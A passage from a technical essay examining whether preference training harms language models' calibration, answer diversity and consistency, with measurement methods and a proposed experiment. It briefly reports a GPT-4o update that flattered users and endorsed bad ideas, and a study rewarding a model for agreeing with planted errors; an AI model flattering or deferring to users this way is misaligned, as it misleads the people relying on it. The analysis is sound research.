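$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their average confidence. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right, the calibration error is 0.05. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after RLHF.

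Later work mostly agrees. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in different ways and found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning degraded it. The objectives themselves explain a good deal of this. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell which case it is in. The imitation loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. The expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1. For DPO, if A wins 70% of the pairs and the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the loss is lowest when

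$$\sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\Big) = 0.7$$

With β at 0.05, the value used in the study, this gives odds of about 23 million to 1. Training stops long before reaching those odds, but it pushes towards near-certainty throughout.

The comparison in *Know When You're Wrong* probably isn't a fair test of ordinary DPO. On two of its tasks every rejected response was an empty string, so the model could learn from those pairs only that some answer is better than none.

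*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were badly overconfident on mathematics even before reinforcement learning with checkable answers, with calibration errors above 0.3, and that the training made this worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changed how GRPO computes advantages and avoided this harm to calibration in two Qwen models, with accuracy at least as good as GRPO's. So penalising wrong answers doesn't have to harm calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted errors would also harm calibration, but the decline was not statistically significant.

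If coherence means agreement between attempts, poor calibration is closer to coherence than to incoherence. By Rabanser and colleagues' measure, a model that gives the right answer with a probability of 0.7 scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16, for consistency. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the score to 0.96, even if the model has no good grounds for such confidence.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. This is inconsistent, because who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is right. But these models had been through SFT as well as preference training, so the finding can't be attributed to penalties.

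### Answers that become more alike

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the diversity of OLMo 3's answers across its training stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Branch | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
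|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93 |

Imitation caused most of the loss of diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the Think examples coming from only two teacher models. DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct branch than from the Think branch, but the Instruct branch still had more of it to begin with at that stage. The models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their diversity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalties by themselves make a model repetitive.

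Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems in a single attempt and the final Think model solved 93%, though both solved nearly all of them at least once in 16 attempts. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On precise instruction following, 83% of the loss in diversity remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On one programming test, 38% remained. In creative writing, stories from the Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons but resembled one another far more.

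A mathematical argument suggests that reinforcement learning should narrow a model's answers even when several are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a softmax over complete answers, trained by small steps to maximise expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer *i* and $a_i$ its reward minus the average reward, then

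$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.5. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the log of their probability ratio grows at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The ratio grows only because the first answer was already more likely than the second.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. The ratio between equally good answers grows more slowly than the exponential rate they describe, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear. In this example, the ratio between the two right answers grows from 1.5 to only about 4.8 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, though it would grow further if many wrong answers shared the initial probability of 0.5. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues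 propose dividing each reward by how often that answer occurs in the group, so that rare right answers get larger rewards. This reduced collapse on a grid puzzle, a reasoning benchmark and a molecule-design task.

Losing variety makes a model less useful for brainstorming or for representing a range of opinions, but it is not incoherence either. However, on questions about contested values, the Think model's answers had become much more similar in wording yet still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was sampling from a range of legitimate views or being inconsistent.

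### When users say a model has got worse

Users have long complained that chatbots have become lazier or less intelligent. In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm these complaints. Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

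The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these tests measured behaviour, not ability. Every number in the primality test was prime, so a model could score almost perfectly by always answering "prime" and almost zero by always answering "not prime". The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running unless someone removed them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy dropped from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to requests for step-by-step reasoning, which is also a change in behaviour. OpenAI had not published what it changed between the versions, so outsiders could not link any of this to preference training.

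Formatting alone can sharply lower a benchmark score. While building OLMo 3, its developers put special chat-format tokens into some late pretraining data. The model then printed those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. *Olmo 3* attributes most of the drop to answers that the scoring software could not read.

Infrastructure bugs can also make a model seem less coherent. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had deteriorated. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three such bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third disrupted the selection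 of the most likely tokens. A reader of the collapse experiments might attribute the stray characters to bad preference training, but training did not cause them.

In another case, the complaints did lead back to training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Preference training with a badly chosen reward had made the product worse, though the model flattered people quite consistently.

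Some complaints also arise by chance. Suppose a model fails 20% of tasks at random and each user gives it ten tasks a day. About 12% of users will see four or more failures each day, so out of a million users, about 120,000 will have reason to think the model has changed. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In the repeated OLMo 3 run that Latif and colleagues describe, both runs used settings that should always pick the most likely token, but only 63% of the responses on one benchmark and 55% on the other were identical.

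User reports are still useful for detecting problems. Anthropic's users noticed bugs that its own tests had missed. But finding the cause requires access to the weights, the serving software and the training history, which users of a commercial model don't have.

### What progress on long tasks rules out

Language models have become better at long software tasks as developers have come to rely much more on preference training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that training steadily destroyed coherence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research group METR timed human professionals on software tasks and worked out how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to 50%. For the best models, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

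This rules out a harm large enough to cancel the gains from everything else, but not a smaller harm that is still substantial. If preference training shortened the manageable task length by a fifth, the loss would equal a little over two months of progress at that rate, and a loss of half would equal seven months. Detecting either loss would require a version of the same model trained without the penalties.

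## How to measure the effects

A version of the same model without the penalties would help only if researchers also knew what to measure. Most available measures can give normal results while something is going wrong.

### Signs of instability during training

Developers usually watch the loss, the margin and the ranking accuracy (the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response scores higher). In *ECHO*'s driving runs, ranking accuracy levelled off at 93–97% within 300 to 500 steps whether or not the model collapsed, and the margin kept growing. Among the runs without a remedy, the one with the largest margin usually collapsed.

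Loss, margin and ranking accuracy barely change when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall by similar amounts. They are also computed on existing answers, with the model given the actual preceding words at every position, so they don't test the text that the model writes by itself.

Recording the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately takes almost no extra work and shows whether both are falling. It doesn't show where the lost probability went, so developers also need to read samples, not just count repetitions. In *ECHO*, tripling the SimPO training of a Llama-3-8B model produced no samples that counted as degenerate. But the tokens in those samples had an average probability of about 2% under the starting model, compared with 26% for samples taken after the usual amount of training. A drop like that could also mean that the text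 had improved, but by then two reward models preferred the starting model's answers.

The gradient norm rose late in the search-agent runs, but it can also fall after a collapse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the model began to give nearly identical answers to each prompt. Every advantage became zero, so the gradient norm dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003. The KL penalty then pulled the KL distance down from a spike of 0.742 to 0.055, the lowest final value in five rounds of training. Someone who checked only the end of each round would have judged the collapsed model the most stable. The KL distance was also measured from the previous round's model, so it did not measure the total drift from the original model.

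*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls entropy the most predictive signal. It treats a fall from about 0.4 per token towards 0.05 as a warning of collapse, and reports that most failed runs show a warning sign like this 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks. But entropy also falls in good runs. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which trained language-model agents with GRPO, entropy dipped below 0.1 in three healthy runs. In one of them, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Falling entropy was a usable alarm only when combined with two other signs, one of which was that output length had stopped varying. The alarm's thresholds were based on only four collapsed runs.

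In reinforcement learning, developers can also track the training-inference mismatch. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that the mismatch was often the earliest sign of collapse. The measure doesn't apply to DPO on a fixed set of pairs, because that involves no sampling.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, conclude that no single signal reliably shows how close a run is to collapse. They deliberately disturb training and check whether it recovers. On a simulated running robot, one brief spike in the learning rate permanently ruined a PPO run, while two other algorithms that had been scoring about as well remained stable. Such tests can expose fragility that would not show up in an undisturbed run. They found their warning pattern, a joint drift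 of several signals, by looking back at completed runs, as *ECHO* did with its early warning in the hidden-state offset.

Repeating the run with different random seeds is expensive but hard to replace. Lee and colleagues trained twice without a length penalty on wrong answers, changing only the seed, and one run collapsed while the other didn't. A few successful runs are also weak evidence that a recipe is stable. If a recipe collapses 45% of the time, five runs in a row will still all succeed about one time in twenty.

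### Splitting error into bias and variance

A stable training run can still produce an inconsistent model. Hägele and colleagues measure inconsistency by adapting a standard statistical method that splits error into bias and variance. They ask a finished model the same question many times, changing the random seed and, on multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average.

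The arithmetic is easiest with the Brier score. Let *y* be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option, let *f* describe the answer from one attempt in the same way, and let $\bar f$ be the average of *f* over all attempts. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

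Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error. Their main results use a similar split based on KL divergence, and the Brier version shows the same patterns.

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. It chooses the right option four times and each of two wrong options three times. Each wrong answer has an error of 2 (1 for missing the right option and 1 for choosing a wrong one), so the average error is 1.20. The average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which gives a squared bias of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The remaining 0.66 is variance, which makes up 0.66/1.20 = 0.55 of the average error.

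| Ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 right, 6 on one wrong option | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 right, 3 and 3 on two wrong options | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model that is right nine times out of ten has the highest error-incoherence in the table. If a model gives only two answers to a question and is right with probability *p*, its error is 2(1 − *p*) and its variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of *p*. Training that made the model more accurate on this question would therefore raise its error-incoherence.

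The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises the same objection, that an almost flawless model can count as highly incoherent while a broken one that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. One of the study's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the study had not measured whether errors within a single transcript are related. Users who complain that a model loses track of what it was saying are usually describing a single transcript.

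A before-and-after test should therefore report error and variance separately. Between the last two rows of the table, variance falls from 0.66 to 0.18 even though error-incoherence rises. Both models must also be given the same number of attempts, because a small sample understates the variance. The understatement averages 10% with ten attempts and about 3% with thirty. Hägele and colleagues generally used at least thirty.

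They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than that question's median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. But a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so length can't be the whole cause.

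*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of a question's options than a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions and not from the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The study compared the base, instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3 only on accuracy. It can't show whether error-incoherence rose or fell between those stages, so it isn't evidence that preference training increased error-incoherence.

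### Consistency across rewordings

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording of the question. In one setup, they collected six answers to each of two paraphrases, represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, and split the total variance into variance between paraphrases and variance within them. Random sampling alone would put about a sixth of the variance between paraphrases. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, the share was 34.0% on a set of trivia questions and 25.5% on a second set of factual questions. For the chat version, trained with RLHF, it was 38.0% and 32.1%.

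This doesn't necessarily show that preference training makes a model more sensitive to wording, because a share can mislead here, as it does with error-incoherence. If the variance between paraphrases stays at 1 while the variance within each paraphrase falls from 3 to 1, the share of variance that lies between paraphrases rises from 25% to 50%, although wording matters no more than before. The gap between the two Llama models also shrank to about one point with six paraphrases and two answers per paraphrase.

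The chat model had also been through SFT, which may have the opposite effect. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that SFT made them less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A comparison of base and chat models therefore combines at least two effects, and separating them requires a model that has had SFT but no preference training.

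The scoring method can make a model look less consistent than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid answer matching and log-likelihood scoring, and it shrank substantially when a judge model decided whether each answer was correct. Measured consistency also depends on the number of paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that the share of questions that got the same answer for every paraphrase fell with each paraphrase added, up to five, so tests that use different numbers of paraphrases can't be compared.

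*RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrased questions, scores a model by the standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings. Like Rabanser and colleagues' ratio, this measure can miss inconsistency in a model that gets different questions right each time. Counting the questions whose answers change avoids this problem.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence in free-form answers by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning. If 35 responses mean "Paris", 10 mean "Rome" and 5 mean "Berlin", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%.

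They applied this measure to three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the same model after SFT, and that model after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This comparison comes closer to isolating preference training than most comparisons of released models, but it covers only one family of models and can't separate the effect of penalising rejected responses from the effect of rewarding chosen ones.

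Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models. On grade-school mathematics, a base model's most common answer was almost always right but often only narrowly ahead of the others, so the model was underconfident. A test must therefore have every model answer in the same style. It should also present answers to every model in the same way, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who the answer is attributed to.

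Poor calibration may also come from the scoring rule rather than from penalties as such. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing can then raise a model's score but never lower it, so training for a higher score rewards unjustified confidence. Good calibration doesn't prove ability, either. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a model that gives every question a 50% chance of yes is perfectly calibrated but useless.

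### The same question in short and long contexts

When researchers ask a model the same question in short and long contexts, the text they use as filler can determine the result. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence at its original distance from the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens, which suggests that length itself lowers performance.

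*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes this. The task was to recall a four-digit code from a sentence in the context. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–99% of the time when the filler was visible, but only 48–54% of the time when the same filler was hidden. Hidden filler is a poor control for length because hiding text leaves a gap in the positions that never occurred in the model's training. Accuracy was only 11–21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more when the context contained statements in the same format as the evidence, some of which gave a different code for the same item.

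Liu's recall tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and neutral text may still lower accuracy in other tasks. On general knowledge questions, about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, and blank space lowered it to 36.0%. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that irrelevant text clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, but had little effect on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer. A fair test should therefore keep the context length and the position of the evidence fixed, include both neutral and conflicting text, and test reasoning as well as recall.

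### An experiment that would separate the claims

With these instruments, one experiment could test all three claims. It would start from a single model that has been through SFT but not preference training, and that can already handle 256,000 tokens. The researchers would train copies of it in four ways:

- SFT on the chosen responses only.
- DPO on the chosen and rejected responses to the same prompts.
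- Negative-only training on the same rejected responses. NPO would suit this better than gradient ascent, which is already known to wreck models.
- SFT on unrelated harmless text of the same length, to show what any fine-tuning does.

The copies should be compared at equal KL distance from the starting model, measured per token on a fixed set of short prompts. Otherwise one method might look worse only because it changed the model more, which may explain several of the results on safety and long contexts. The long prompts should not be used for this matching, since changes in behaviour on them are part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

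Matching copies by how far they have moved from the original model has a drawback for negative-only training. Removing an answer that had a probability of 0.001 moves the distribution by only about 0.001 nats, so the negative-only copy might need far more training than the others to reach the same distance, and could collapse on the way. Penalties might also do harm by moving a model further, and matching would hide that harm. The researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout each run and also compare the copies at equal numbers of training steps.

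Each copy would then answer the same questions repeatedly and in several wordings, in contexts of 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. RULER could supply the recall questions. A reasoning question might require the model to reach a conclusion by combining several premises stated early in the context. Two questions about the same premise, placed far apart in one transcript, could also reveal contradictions.

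| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| More seeds collapse under DPO or negative-only training than under either kind of SFT | Penalties make training unstable |
| DPO scores lower than chosen-only SFT by a similar amount at every length | Penalties cost the model ability |
| DPO answers vary or contradict one another more than SFT answers, and the gap widens with length | Penalties harm coherence over long contexts |
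| All four copies get worse by the same amount | Fine-tuning in general does the harm |
| Penalised behaviour returns in long contexts, and more often after stronger penalties | The suppression hypothesis |

If only the negative-only copy fell behind, the problem would be penalties without enough good text to balance them. An experiment with DPO also wouldn't settle the question for reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with stale samples and numerics. A second version of the experiment could follow Zhu and colleagues, who separated training on right answers from training on wrong ones.

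### How many questions and seeds

Small effects need large tests. Suppose the copy without penalties answers 70% of questions correctly and the researchers want to detect a fall of 2 points. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power), the number of independent questions for each copy is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\; p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}200$$

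where *p* is the accuracy and δ the difference to detect. Most of the tests in the studies above are much smaller. Liu's tests on general knowledge used 1,000 questions, which left a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

Giving both copies the same questions reduces the number. McNemar's test, which Liu used, counts only the questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share *d* of the total, the researchers need roughly

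$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}$$

If only the first copy is right on 6% of questions and only the second is right on 4%, *d* is 0.10 and about 2,000 questions are enough. If *d* is 0.20, it takes about 3,900.

The claim that the gap between DPO and SFT is wider at 256,000 tokens than at 4,000 is harder to test, because it requires estimating two gaps and comparing them. Detecting a 2-point widening takes twice as many independent questions, about 16,500 for each copy at each length, though pairing reduces that number here too. Thirty attempts at each of 1,000 questions don't count as 30,000 independent questions, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

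Adding test questions can't make up for training with too few seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs that differ only in their seed, detecting a 2-point difference between methods takes at least four seeds per method, even if the test measures each run's accuracy exactly. If the standard deviation is 2 points, it takes about sixteen.

A large laboratory would have enough compute for the testing itself. Testing four methods with five seeds each on 2,000 questions, once per question with 256,000 tokens of context, would process about 10 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model used about fifteen times as many in its short-context SFT stage alone. Thirty attempts at every question would take much more compute, but researchers could repeat only a smaller set of questions and reuse each question's processed context across attempts.
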